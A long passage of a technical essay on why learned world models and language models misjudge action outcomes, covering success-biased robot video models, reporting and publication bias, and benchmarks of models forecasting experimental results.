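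In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 model configurations for this. They altered successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early, and checked whether the predicted video showed a failure. One model, DreamDojo with 2 billion parameters, predicted failure for 48.7% of the altered actions. After further training on demonstrations by a humanoid robot, most of them successful, this fell to 23.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks that the model showed as completed rose from 14% to 92%. A test of ordinary actions alone would have shown only the improvement. The version with 14 billion parameters predicted failure for 12.8% of the altered actions both before and after the extra training.

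Yang and colleagues inferred from the physics of each task that the altered actions would fail, whereas Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, ran the actions on a real robot arm. They adapted a video model to a new scene using only successful demonstrations of the arm moving a cup. For 65 of 71 action sequences that had failed on the real arm, the model's prediction was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. The distance measure exaggerates the problem somewhat. In a smaller comparison, it classed 13 of 15 predictions for failing actions as successes, while human raters classed 8 that way.

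If each situation in the data appears with only one action, a model can learn to ignore its action input. Xu and colleagues prove that ignoring it increases the loss when the data include pairs of actions with different outcomes in the same situation. For a pair in which one action succeeds and the other fails, a predictor that ignores the action does best by giving both a success probability of 0.5, for a total logarithmic loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, while one that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero.

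Xu and colleagues then compared training data for a model that scores how likely an action is to succeed. The original data already included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records. The researchers added either failures from running the robot's own policy or failures from altered demonstrations, in equal numbers and with the same additional successes. They tested the results on 484 other failing action sequences and their successful counterparts:

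| Training data | Failing actions scored above 0.5 | Mean score of failing actions | Mean score of successful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 79.1% | 0.601 | 0.603 |
| More training on the original data | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| Policy's own failures added | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 |
| Failures from altered demonstrations added | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 |

Adding the policy's own failures mostly lowered all the scores, whereas the altered demonstrations, which keep the original actions up to the point of change, taught the model to distinguish successful actions from failing ones. A low rate of false optimism can be misleading on its own. On another set of tasks, a model scored only 2.5% of failing actions above 0.5, but it also scored 99.4% of successful actions as failures.

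### When the arm is right and the object is wrong

A model may respond to an unfamiliar action and still get its result wrong. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes predictions in which the arm moves plausibly but the model gets wrong whether the gripper touches the object. Zhao and colleagues measured this by shifting, rotating or mistiming simulated grasps and comparing the models' predictions with a baseline that repeats the first frame. One model, Cosmos3 Nano, predicted the gripper's path with 38% less error than the baseline, but the object's path with only 3% less. Of the five models tested, the best reduced the object error by 10.4%, and two did worse than the baseline.

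Training on simulated failures, with extra training signals for contact areas and surface motion, cut Cosmos3 Nano's object error by 28% but raised DreamDojo's from 9.57 to 11.62. Adding the missing actions to the training data therefore does not always reduce the error.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on real robots. About 40% of the test segments were failed attempts, while about 20% of the models' training data showed failed or clumsy ones. Over full episodes, the best model scored 73 out of 100 for matching the positions of the robot and the objects, but 60 for the physical outcome.

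Other papers report better results. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows that a model fine-tuned only on successes can generate realistic failures, such as stopping short of the target. That failure is among the easier ones to predict, since it follows from the arm's motion alone, and the model's training before fine-tuning may have included failures. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) shows predictions for new action sequences that match the real outcomes. Both papers present selected examples without an error rate, so they show that optimism is not inevitable but don't establish how common it is.

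### Measuring coverage

An auditor can begin by training a classifier to predict the recorded action from the world model's inputs. If the classifier gives the proposed action a probability of 0.001, 10,000 similar situations would contain about ten examples of it. Most classifiers never output exactly zero, even for actions that a rule forbids, so the auditor should also ask the people who ran the system which actions they would never have taken.

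The weights can also be used to calculate the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. If 99 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four.

Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the average weight across the log equals, in expectation, 1 minus the share of the new policy's decisions that have no support. In the log where engineers restart 90% of faulty servers and no sound ones, evaluating a policy of always restarting gives each of the 1,800 restarts a weight of 1/0.9 and every other record a weight of 0. The average is 0.2, so 80% of the policy's decisions, the restarts of sound servers, have no support. The calculation requires the probabilities with which the old policy acted, and rare actions make it noisy. If the rarest recorded action has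 a probability of 0.01, the paper's guarantee of an estimate within 0.1, with 95% confidence, requires about 1.8 million records.

These checks are needed even when a prediction looks good, because a generative model produces a well-formed output for any input. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes how a model may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data. The picture is sharp, but every later prediction starts from the wrong maze.

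Hansen and Wang trained a model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three possible internal signs of a poor prediction: how much a predicted frame changes when the model decodes and re-encodes it, how much the prediction shifts during the final steps of its generation, and how much predictions differ between random seeds. Higher values of each measure went with worse predictions, with a rank correlation of about 0.80 after adjustment for motion in the scene. Sampling all tasks equally in training, instead of favouring those with more footage, improved all three measures and the predictions, which supports the view that poor coverage was part of the cause. The model had only 350 million parameters, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results hold for larger models or real robots.

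Such signals can miss a confident mistake. If a model has learned that grasps succeed, its predictions may agree across random seeds and all be wrong. Changing the action is therefore a useful additional check. Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions among examples and treated the model as ignoring them if its error rose by less than 10%. When Xu and colleagues froze a robot's recorded actions, reversed their order, or opened both grippers, one released model's predicted success changed by less than 0.01. A larger change would have shown only that the model responds to actions. Testing whether it responds correctly requires pairs of actions with known, different outcomes from the same starting point.

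## Correcting for what people choose to write down

Robot datasets contain mostly successes because people collect demonstrations that work. Text is also a selected sample, because people write about very little of what they do. A language model learns about most actions from what people wrote about them.

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) shows this gap in phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

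They explain this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People don't write "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because readers can infer the second half. This is a problem for learning a world model from text, because people have less reason to mention a consequence the more reliably it follows an action. People also write more about what they care about, so a report on a forest fire will mention the homes it destroyed but probably not the chipmunks it killed.

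Crashes show how large the distortion can be. Gordon and Van Durme set United States statistics for 2006 beside the number of mentions in web text, and dividing one by the other gives the last column:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions of such crashes | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

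The web text also covers older crashes and crashes abroad, so the ratios are useful only for comparing vehicles. A plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

### From failure rates to written accounts

Suppose an action fails 10% of the time, and people write up half of the failures but only 5% of the successes. Out of 1,000 attempts, the 100 failures produce 50 accounts and the 900 successes produce 45, so 53% of the accounts describe a failure. A model that learned the frequencies in these accounts perfectly would overestimate the risk of failure by a factor of about five.

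The calculation is simpler in odds, meaning the number of failures per success:

odds of failure in the accounts = true odds × (reporting rate of failures / reporting rate of successes)

Here the true odds of failure are 1/9 and the reporting rates have a ratio of 10, so the odds among written accounts are 10/9. Because only the ratio matters, halving both reporting rates would leave fewer accounts, but 53% of them would still describe a failure. More text doesn't help. Ten times as many attempts would produce about 500 accounts of failure and 450 of success, and a model trained on them would estimate the same wrong figure with more confidence.

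### Colours, events and the size of the model

A language model does more than count phrases, so it might infer what people leave out. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) tested this on three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, by comparing their scores for actions such as eating, breathing and dying with how often those actions really happen. The models did better than phrase counts on some everyday actions but exaggerated rare events even more than the text did. Overall, they were further from the true distribution than the phrase counts were, with a divergence of 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, against 2.94 for the counts. The models also predicted dramatic outcomes for ordinary actions. When a man turned on a faucet, GPT-2's continuations included both running water and blood sprayed everywhere.

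Colour allows a cleaner test, because people can say what colour things usually are. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects have each of 11 colours. "Green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books, although most people think of bananas as yellow. For objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in those books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time. The best text-only model, RoBERTa, was right 42.9% of the time.

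Much larger models did far better. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 and PaLM on the same objects, with five worked examples in the prompt, and the largest versions scored 82.3% and 80.8%. Smaller versions of GPT-3 agreed more closely with the phrase counts than with human judgments, while the largest version agreed more closely with human judgments. Liu and colleagues warn that the models may have memorised longer passages that state the typical colour, and that it is too early to generalise from colour to other kinds of knowledge. General statements about how often a particular maintenance command fails are probably harder to find in print than ones about the colour of bananas.

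Events are closer to what a world model has to predict. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova et al., 2022) tested whether five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, gave a higher probability to the more plausible of two sentences. When one sentence described an impossible event, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models were 93% to 98% accurate. When both events were possible but one was less likely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they were 74% to 84% accurate, compared with 95% for people. This gap was smaller for larger models but did not close. A reviewer mostly needs to tell likely events from unlikely ones, because the outcomes of a proposed action are usually all possible.

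### What captions leave out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that scale does not fix some omissions in the data used to train vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Someone who captions a photograph of a boy throwing a ball won't add that the ball will fall, although stating this could help a model learn what follows a throw. Kamath and colleagues estimate that in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, 0.1% of captions state a spatial relation, 0.2% a temporal one, 0.1% a negation and 1.7% a count.

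They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model trained only on LAION, with different model sizes and amounts of data. With more computing power, counting improved slowly, negation barely improved, and spatial and temporal reasoning did not improve. Captions translated from other languages did not help overall, which suggests that speakers of those languages leave out the same things.

Asking for the missing information worked better. Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, an older image dataset, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% a temporal relation. When the instructions asked for both, the shares rose to 52% and 44%. To test whether such data would improve a model, they trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model, on 26,000 further examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from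 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same number of ordinary examples. The gain is small, and the counting examples came from an existing dataset, not from the new captions.

Kamath and colleagues also tested commercial models from 2024: GPT-4o and o1, two versions of Gemini 1.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best scores were 98.5% for spatial relations, 97% for temporal ones, 92.3% for counting and 64.7% for negation, while people scored 100% on all four. The companies do not disclose their training data, so we can't tell whether these results are due to scale or targeted data.

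The result carries over only partly to current models. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It scored 96.0 on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, about the same as people (95.8), but 82.7 on counting, well below people (94.0). Following changes over time also remains hard. In *Plan-Bench* (2026), the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.3% on tracking the progress of a task but 30.0% on persistent counting. *TuringSpace* (2026), which uses interactive puzzles, found that tasks combining space and time were the hardest category for almost all the commercial models it tested. These three benchmarks differ from the ones Kamath and colleagues used, and none isolates negation. The fact that captions rarely mention a skill is therefore no longer a reason to assume that a current model lacks spatial skills, but it is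 still a reason to test counting and temporal predictions separately.

### Publication bias and the null result gap

Scientific papers have the opposite bias, because journals favour experiments that worked. If people wrote up successes with probability 0.5 and failures with probability 0.05, the action that fails 10% of the time would fail in about 1% of accounts. Incident reports probably make an action look more dangerous than it is, and research papers make it look more effective, so no single correction suits a model trained on both.

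Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison from psychology that indicates the size of the effect. Of 152 standard papers, 96% reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals guarantee to publish whatever the outcome. The odds of a positive result were about 30 times higher in the standard papers, but this ratio measures the effect only if both groups tested equally promising hypotheses. Some of the difference may come from researchers reanalysing their data until a result looked positive, which is harder to correct than a missing paper because the published result is itself wrong.

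In June 2026, Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposed a measure of this distortion called the null result gap:

Δ = P(reported as positive | published) − P(true | published)

In this definition, "true" includes hypotheses that are confirmed when others repeat the experiment. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that 92% of hypotheses in the literature are reported as successful and takes a replication rate of 36% from a project that repeated 100 studies. The gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates and chose these fields because their replication problems are unusually well documented, so the estimates are weak evidence about science as a whole.

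Chauhan also argues that AI systems that do research can widen the gap when they retrieve papers, write up the evidence and evaluate the result. Multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for these stages give a total amplification of 2.18. This figure is only illustrative, because the multipliers are rounded guesses based on related studies and nobody measured them in a working system. Multiplying 0.56 by 2.18 gives 1.22, which is too large to be a difference between two probabilities, so Chauhan treats the product as an index.

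The definition is limited for predicting actions because both of its terms cover only published hypotheses. Suppose researchers try 100 treatments, ten work, and journals publish only those ten. Every published claim is true, so Δ is zero, yet the success rate in the journals a model trains on is 100%, while the real rate is 10%. The null result gap measures how many published successes are false, but a reviewer who wants to know how often such an action works also needs the unpublished failures.

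It is less clear than either paper suggests whether language models inherit the optimism of the literature. Lee proposed a direct test, in which models would estimate the chances of success of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the information available at the start, but did not run it. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in biology in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They gave models results from earlier experiments and had them estimate the probability that a hypothesis was true, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were underconfident, in that more of the hypotheses were true than their probabilities implied. However, Igoe and colleagues had selected the hypotheses so that half were true. If fewer are true in practice, the models' low probabilities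 might be more accurate in ordinary use than in the test. A model could also underestimate the chance that an effect exists and still overestimate its size when it does.

### Why randomisation does not remove the bias

Assigning actions by coin toss removes confounding, because confounding arises before the action. It does not remove reporting bias, which arises after the outcome, when the result influences which cases anyone can read about.

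Suppose the first server company assigns restarts at random, so that the risk of an outage is 9.6% with a restart and 20% without one. A model learns about these incidents only from the engineers' write-ups, which cover half of the outages and 5% of the other incidents. Because outages are ten times as likely to be written up, the odds of an outage in the write-ups are ten times too high in both groups. Outages make up 52% of the written-up incidents with a restart and 71% of those without. Both risks are far too high, but restarting still looks better. When reporting depends only on the outcome, it multiplies both odds by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which select people by whether they have a disease.

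The cancellation fails if the action also affects what people report. Engineers might find an outage more remarkable after a restart, and write up half of those outages but only a tenth of the outages on servers they left alone. Outages then appear in 52% of the accounts with a restart and 33% of those without, so restarting looks harmful even though it helps and was assigned by coin toss. Adding the hidden fault to every account would not fix this, because the outage rates in the accounts would still be wrong for both faulty and sound servers.

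### Counting the cases nobody wrote about

The most direct remedy is a complete log, in which a machine automatically records every case, including uneventful ones. An AI agent's tool calls are easy to log this way, and the log should include calls that failed or changed nothing. A complete log can still be confounded, as the server company's original log was.

When nobody can log everything, a registry can at least show how many studies were attempted. Researchers enter a study before they know its result, as they do for clinical trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. If a registry lists 100 trials and 60 of them report results, including 54 successes, the success rate among all 100 lies between 54% and 94%. The published results alone would suggest 90%. Chauhan proposes machine-readable databases of null results, with the protocol and effect size of each experiment, and wants developers to disclose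 what share of the claims in a training corpus are negative. Lee adds that a record of failure should state whether the method was flawed or a sound experiment found no effect, since only the sound experiment is evidence about the action. Lee also cites a study in which training on failed chemical reactions improved a language model's predictions of reaction outcomes.

Another option is to ask people for base rates, as Paik and colleagues did for colours. An engineer who has restarted thousands of servers can estimate how often nothing went wrong, which incident reports don't record. This works for events that people see often, but their estimates for rare events may come from the same reports the model was trained on.

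Gordon and Van Durme point out that sentences expressing surprise can indicate what usually happens. For example, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Shwartz and Choi tried using statements of this form to help models choose between possible causes and effects, but accuracy usually fell, partly because the models were insensitive to negation.

If an auditor knows the reporting rates, weighting each account by the inverse of its rate recovers the true frequency. In the example with 95 accounts, the 50 failures get a weight of 2 and the 45 successes a weight of 20. The weighted totals are 100 and 900, so the failure rate is again 10%. To estimate the rates, an auditor could draw a random sample of attempts from a complete log and check how many led to a written account. The result depends heavily on these estimates. If the auditor believed that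 failures were 5 times as likely as successes to be written up, instead of 10 times, the corrected failure rate would be 18%, and with a ratio of 20 it would be 5%. The rates also vary between kinds of text, so each kind needs a separate estimate. If people never write about an outcome, there are no accounts of it to reweight, just as there are no records of an action that nobody took.

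## Learning from written reports of experiments

Reweighting written accounts can correct how often an outcome appears in them, but it can't remove confounding from the actions they describe. Some accounts avoid confounding because they describe what happened when someone deliberately changed one thing. A language model that has never restarted a server can learn what a restart does from such an account.

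### What a text can carry

If the first server company tossed a coin in each of 1,000 incidents to decide whether to restart the server, it might report 48 outages among the 500 restarted servers and 100 among the 500 left alone. A model that learned this sentence passively, by predicting words, would have the interventional risks, 0.096 and 0.20, even if it knew nothing about faults. This doesn't contradict the theorem that observations alone cannot determine the effects of interventions, because the sentence summarises an experiment in which people assigned restarts at random, a premise that the log lacks.

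Troubleshooting threads are weaker evidence. Suppose someone writes that restarting a machine changed nothing, but that it booted after they replaced the power supply. They tried both actions on the same machine with the same fault, whereas in the company's log the restarted servers differed from the others. But the machine might have recovered without the new power supply, and people who never solved their problem may not have reported back.

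A manual describes the mechanism directly. For example, a warning that a restart during a write can corrupt the database states how the outcome depends on the action, which is the third function in the structural model of the servers. Such a statement can cover cases missing from every log, such as restarts of healthy servers at a company that restarts only faulty ones.

The training text also contains incident reports, in which outages follow restarts. A model may therefore have learned values close to both 0.096 and 0.283, and its answer may depend on whether the prompt resembles a trial report or an incident report. A reviewer would do better to ask the model what a randomised trial of the action would find than what usually happens after the action.

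### When a reported effect applies to a new case

A reported effect applies to a new case if the action works through the same mechanism there, the new population resembles the one studied in whatever changes the effect, and the report is honest.

Populations can differ even when the mechanism is the same. If z stands for the features that change the effect, and its effect is the same in both places, then

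P_new(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P_trial(y | do(a), z) P_new(z)

This has the same form as the back-door formula, but the risks come from the trial and the weights from the new setting. For other companies whose servers respond to restarts as the first company's do, it gives:

| Share of faulty servers | Outage risk with restart | Outage risk without restart | Reduction, in percentage points | Ratio of risks |
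|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.039 | 0.088 | 4.9 | 0.45 |
| 20% (the trial) | 0.096 | 0.200 | 10.4 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.248 | 0.500 | 25.2 | 0.50 |

The reduction varies fivefold, but the ratio barely changes, because a restart multiplies the risk by 0.5 on faulty servers and by 0.4 on sound ones, and the overall ratio always lies between these values. A reader who has only the trial's averages would therefore do better here to carry over the ratio than the reduction. The formula requires separate results for faulty and sound servers.

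Language models seem to predict average effects better than interactions, which are differences in an effect between groups or conditions. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

Reweighting does not help if the mechanism differs between the two settings. At the second server company, the restart procedure itself causes outages, so the first company's trial would mislead reviewers there no matter how closely they matched the servers. Publication bias can also make the average reported effect too high, even if every account is honest.

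Even trials of the same programme are poor predictors of one another's results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) reused an earlier collection of 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme. It includes 47 combinations of a programme and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, with at least three papers each. Vivalt predicted each paper's result from the others. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations (SD) of the outcome across individuals. For comparison, the restart's reduction of 10.4 percentage points is 0.26 SD.

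The mean squared error of these predictions was 0.095. Calculated from Vivalt's figures, the error from always predicting no effect would have been about 0.108, so the other trials helped only a little on this measure, which weights large errors heavily. Knowing more about each setting did not help much either. In the median combination, the single most useful characteristic of the studies explained about 10% of the variation in their true effects.

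### Forecasting survey and field experiments

A language model could predict a trial's result more accurately than an average of similar trials would, because it can also draw on trials of related programmes and on descriptions of the setting. Researchers test this by having models forecast experiments whose results the models have not seen.

Ashokkumar and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and nearly 120,000 participants. GPT-4 predicted a respondent's answer from the experimental message, the survey question and a description of the respondent. The predicted effect was the difference between the average predicted answers under two conditions.

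These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The researchers also tested predictions of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which each compare many interventions on the same outcome. The correlations there were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice the real change. Such predictions can be used to identify the best message, but not to decide whether any of the messages is worth its cost. Combining GPT-4's predictions with people's forecasts was more accurate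 than using either alone.

Vivalt asked newer models to estimate the effect directly instead of simulating respondents. The questions came from plans that economists had registered before running their studies, almost all of which were randomised trials. The studies covered subjects such as tutoring, job search, loneliness and electricity use. Each question specified the intervention, outcome, sample and unit. The models had no internet access, and the results appeared after their training data ended. Of 14,103 questions drawn from 39 papers, 1,459 from 36 papers could be matched closely enough to a published result.

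OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the latest cutoff, so Vivalt tested it only on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for predicting the average effect of the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, while the other papers' average had an error of 0.035 and always predicting zero had an error of 0.040.

Part of that error is not the model's fault. A trial estimates the true effect with sampling error, so even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the published number. Vivalt corrects for this by subtracting the squared standard error from each squared miss:

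corrected error = weighted average of [(forecast − reported effect)² − (standard error)²]

On the 538 questions where this was possible, Astra's error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for predicting no effect. This is a 62% reduction, up from 50% on the same questions before the correction.

The models also gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges tended to accompany larger errors. A reviewer could therefore tell to some extent which of these forecasts to trust.

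It is less certain that the models beat the older method of averaging similar trials. Astra's error is far below the 0.095 from the development programmes, but those programmes had larger effects. When Vivalt rescaled the older results to account for this, their error fell to 0.035. With so few papers, the remaining difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

### Forecasting laboratory results

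Results in the natural sciences look much worse. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) had specialists turn papers published after March 2025 into 405 prediction tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. Each task is to predict an experiment's outcome from a description of the setup and what the researchers measured. The 15 models they tested were right 14% to 26% of the time. Human experts were right about 20% of the time on questions in their own subfields.

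The experts were better than the models at judging when they were likely to be right. They rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the tasks they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever feasibility rating they gave. However, the models did better on tasks that the experts rated as more feasible. A specialist's rating of how predictable an outcome is may therefore be a better guide to a model's reliability than the model's own rating.

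Relevant facts that experts chose from earlier papers raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average. Background facts that the models generated themselves usually lowered it. Accuracy was also higher when the researchers included facts that the models had already learned, so part of the difficulty is selecting the facts relevant to a case.

These scores are out of date. Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard covers the same 15 models, none newer than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and the Claude 4.5 models. Gemini 3 Pro is first at 25.3%. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of more recent models. Twelve frontier models read descriptions of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine and ranked the candidate conditions by outcome, using any tools they needed. On the 100 public tasks, the rank correlation with the real order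 ranged from 0.23 to 0.48. A model with a correlation of 0.48 puts about two out of three pairs in the right order, compared with half by guessing. The models often calculated simple physical or chemical quantities that had no influence on the result.

### Getting the probabilities right

A model can rank hypotheses well and still assign them the wrong probabilities. The biology benchmark by Igoe and colleagues gives models up to 16 earlier results for each hypothesis and covers drug effects on gene activity, genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic variants associated with human traits. Claude Opus 5 achieved an AUC of 0.75 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.74, so both ranked true hypotheses above false ones clearly better than chance. But their Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), were not significantly better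 than the score from always answering 50%.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the correct probability. If a hypothesis is true with probability q and the model states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A lower score is better, and only the first term depends on p, so the best choice is p = q. For q = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 1 gives 0.30. A reward for being on the right side of 50% would be the same for both statements.

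Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with strictly proper scoring rules. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%, and an AUC of 0.82. Much of the original error was in the scale of the probabilities. Rescaling a model's outputs brought its calibration close to that of the trained models, but it left the ranking of predictions unchanged and required a set of known outcomes.

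The researchers also measured how far each new result moved a model's estimate. They fitted a slope that equals 1 when the changes are the right size and is below 1 when they are too large. Every model's changes were too large. Untrained Qwen3, when it answered without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large. One trained version had a slope of 0.89.

In the drug data, all the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs with the same mechanism of action. This is a serious weakness in a model that has to reason from reports of similar actions, because a shared mechanism is the main reason to expect a reported effect to recur. Most of the models also gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effects across the whole genome, which are only indirectly relevant.

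### Why the scores differ so much

The economics and natural science results, which seem to conflict, come from different kinds of questions. Sehwag and colleagues count a numerical answer as correct only if it falls within a range set by experts, whereas Vivalt measures how far it is from the result. If a trial finds an effect of 0.15 SD and a model predicts 0.10, the error is a small 0.05 SD on Vivalt's measure, but the prediction could be incorrect under Sehwag and colleagues' rule.

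The models in SciPredict were more accurate on multiple-choice questions than when they had to write an answer, and numerical answers were generally the hardest. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found a similar gap. GPT-5.4 chose the technical approach behind a later advance from four options 79% of the time, but scored 5 out of 10 when it had to propose an approach itself. It was right 49% of the time about whether a described advance would happen, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time. A reviewer rarely has a list of possible outcomes that is certain to include the right one, so the scores for open questions are more relevant to reviewers.

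The experiments in the benchmarks were also selected differently. Before a trial, economists register a long list of outcomes, many of which barely change. A laboratory finding often gets published because it is new, which probably makes it harder to predict. The experts' low score on SciPredict supports this.

Even within a field, language models contain much more information about some outcomes than others. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures this information as an equivalent sample size, the smallest number of records from which an ordinary machine-learning method would predict as well as the language model. In a survey of American households, it was about 20 records for hourly wages and 600 for home ownership. These figures describe predictions about people and don't measure how well the model predicts the effects of interventions. The paper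 extends the measure to treatment effects, but only where the recorded characteristics include every confounder.

The direction of an effect is easier to forecast when the effect is large. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Those three models then ran the changes, and five models predicted the results. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and all five did better when the researchers left out the changes with the smallest effects.

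The size of the change was harder to predict. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half their variation with the real outcomes. A line fitted to the predictions as a function of the actual changes had a slope of 0.61, from which Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. But even an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would have a slope below 1, because its predictions vary less than the outcomes do.

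A reviewer has the prediction and wants to know the outcome, so the relevant slope comes from regressing the actual changes on the predicted ones. Multiplying this slope by that of the reverse regression gives R², so it is 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80. It was 0.68 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.62 for the weakest model, Kimi K3. For a given prediction, the actual change was therefore smaller on average than predicted. GPT-4 similarly exaggerated effects in survey experiments. A reviewer should therefore scale such predictions down.

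### Leaked results, small effects and familiar interventions

If a model has already read an experiment's results, forecasting them well doesn't show that it can apply reported effects to new cases. *BioStudyBench* (2026) explains that instructing a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve this, because later knowledge still influences its answers. Researchers therefore need to test the model on results that appeared after its training data ended.

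Vivalt excluded any paper with signs of earlier disclosure, including in seminar abstracts and media coverage. Vivalt also removed the most accurately forecast papers one by one, because leaked results would have made those forecasts look the most accurate. Every model still forecast better than the average of the other papers did after almost half the papers had been removed.

The study plans could also reveal results. Three of the 21 papers in Astra's sample had plans that described pilot findings, and those three papers supplied 611 of the 862 questions. But each paper counts equally in the mean squared error. Without those three, Astra's error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average of the other papers.

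Other studies compare forecasts of results from before and after the training cutoff. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) tested how well models prioritise drug targets and found that the AUC was only 0.007 lower after the cutoff (95% interval from 0.035 lower to 0.021 higher). Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was 3.8 percentage points less accurate at choosing the technical approach for advances after its cutoff. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that correlations remained high for experiments still unpublished at GPT-4's cutoff. Leaked results may have raised some scores, but they don't account for most of the accuracy.

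If most interventions have little effect, a forecaster can achieve a small error by always predicting something close to zero. Vivalt's most recent papers reported smaller effects than the full set of 36, and always predicting zero gave an error of 0.040 on them, compared with 0.086 on the full set. The older GPT-5.5's error also fell, from 0.032 on the full set to 0.023 on the recent papers, although the model was the same. Astra scored 0.021 on the recent papers, so most of its apparent lead over GPT-5.5's result on the full set comes from easier questions. Its median error of 0.053 SD would probably be larger for interventions with larger effects. But small effects can't explain why Astra's error was roughly half that of predicting zero on the same questions.

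The remaining possibility, which none of these studies rules out, is that the interventions resembled ones described in the models' training data. Economists have run many trials of tutoring and job-search support, and a model trained on reports of them can estimate a new trial's result from the results of similar ones. In *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, Madden (2025) argues that models succeed by interpolating between well-documented patterns, and that a model tuned for a narrow task might fail badly in a new situation.

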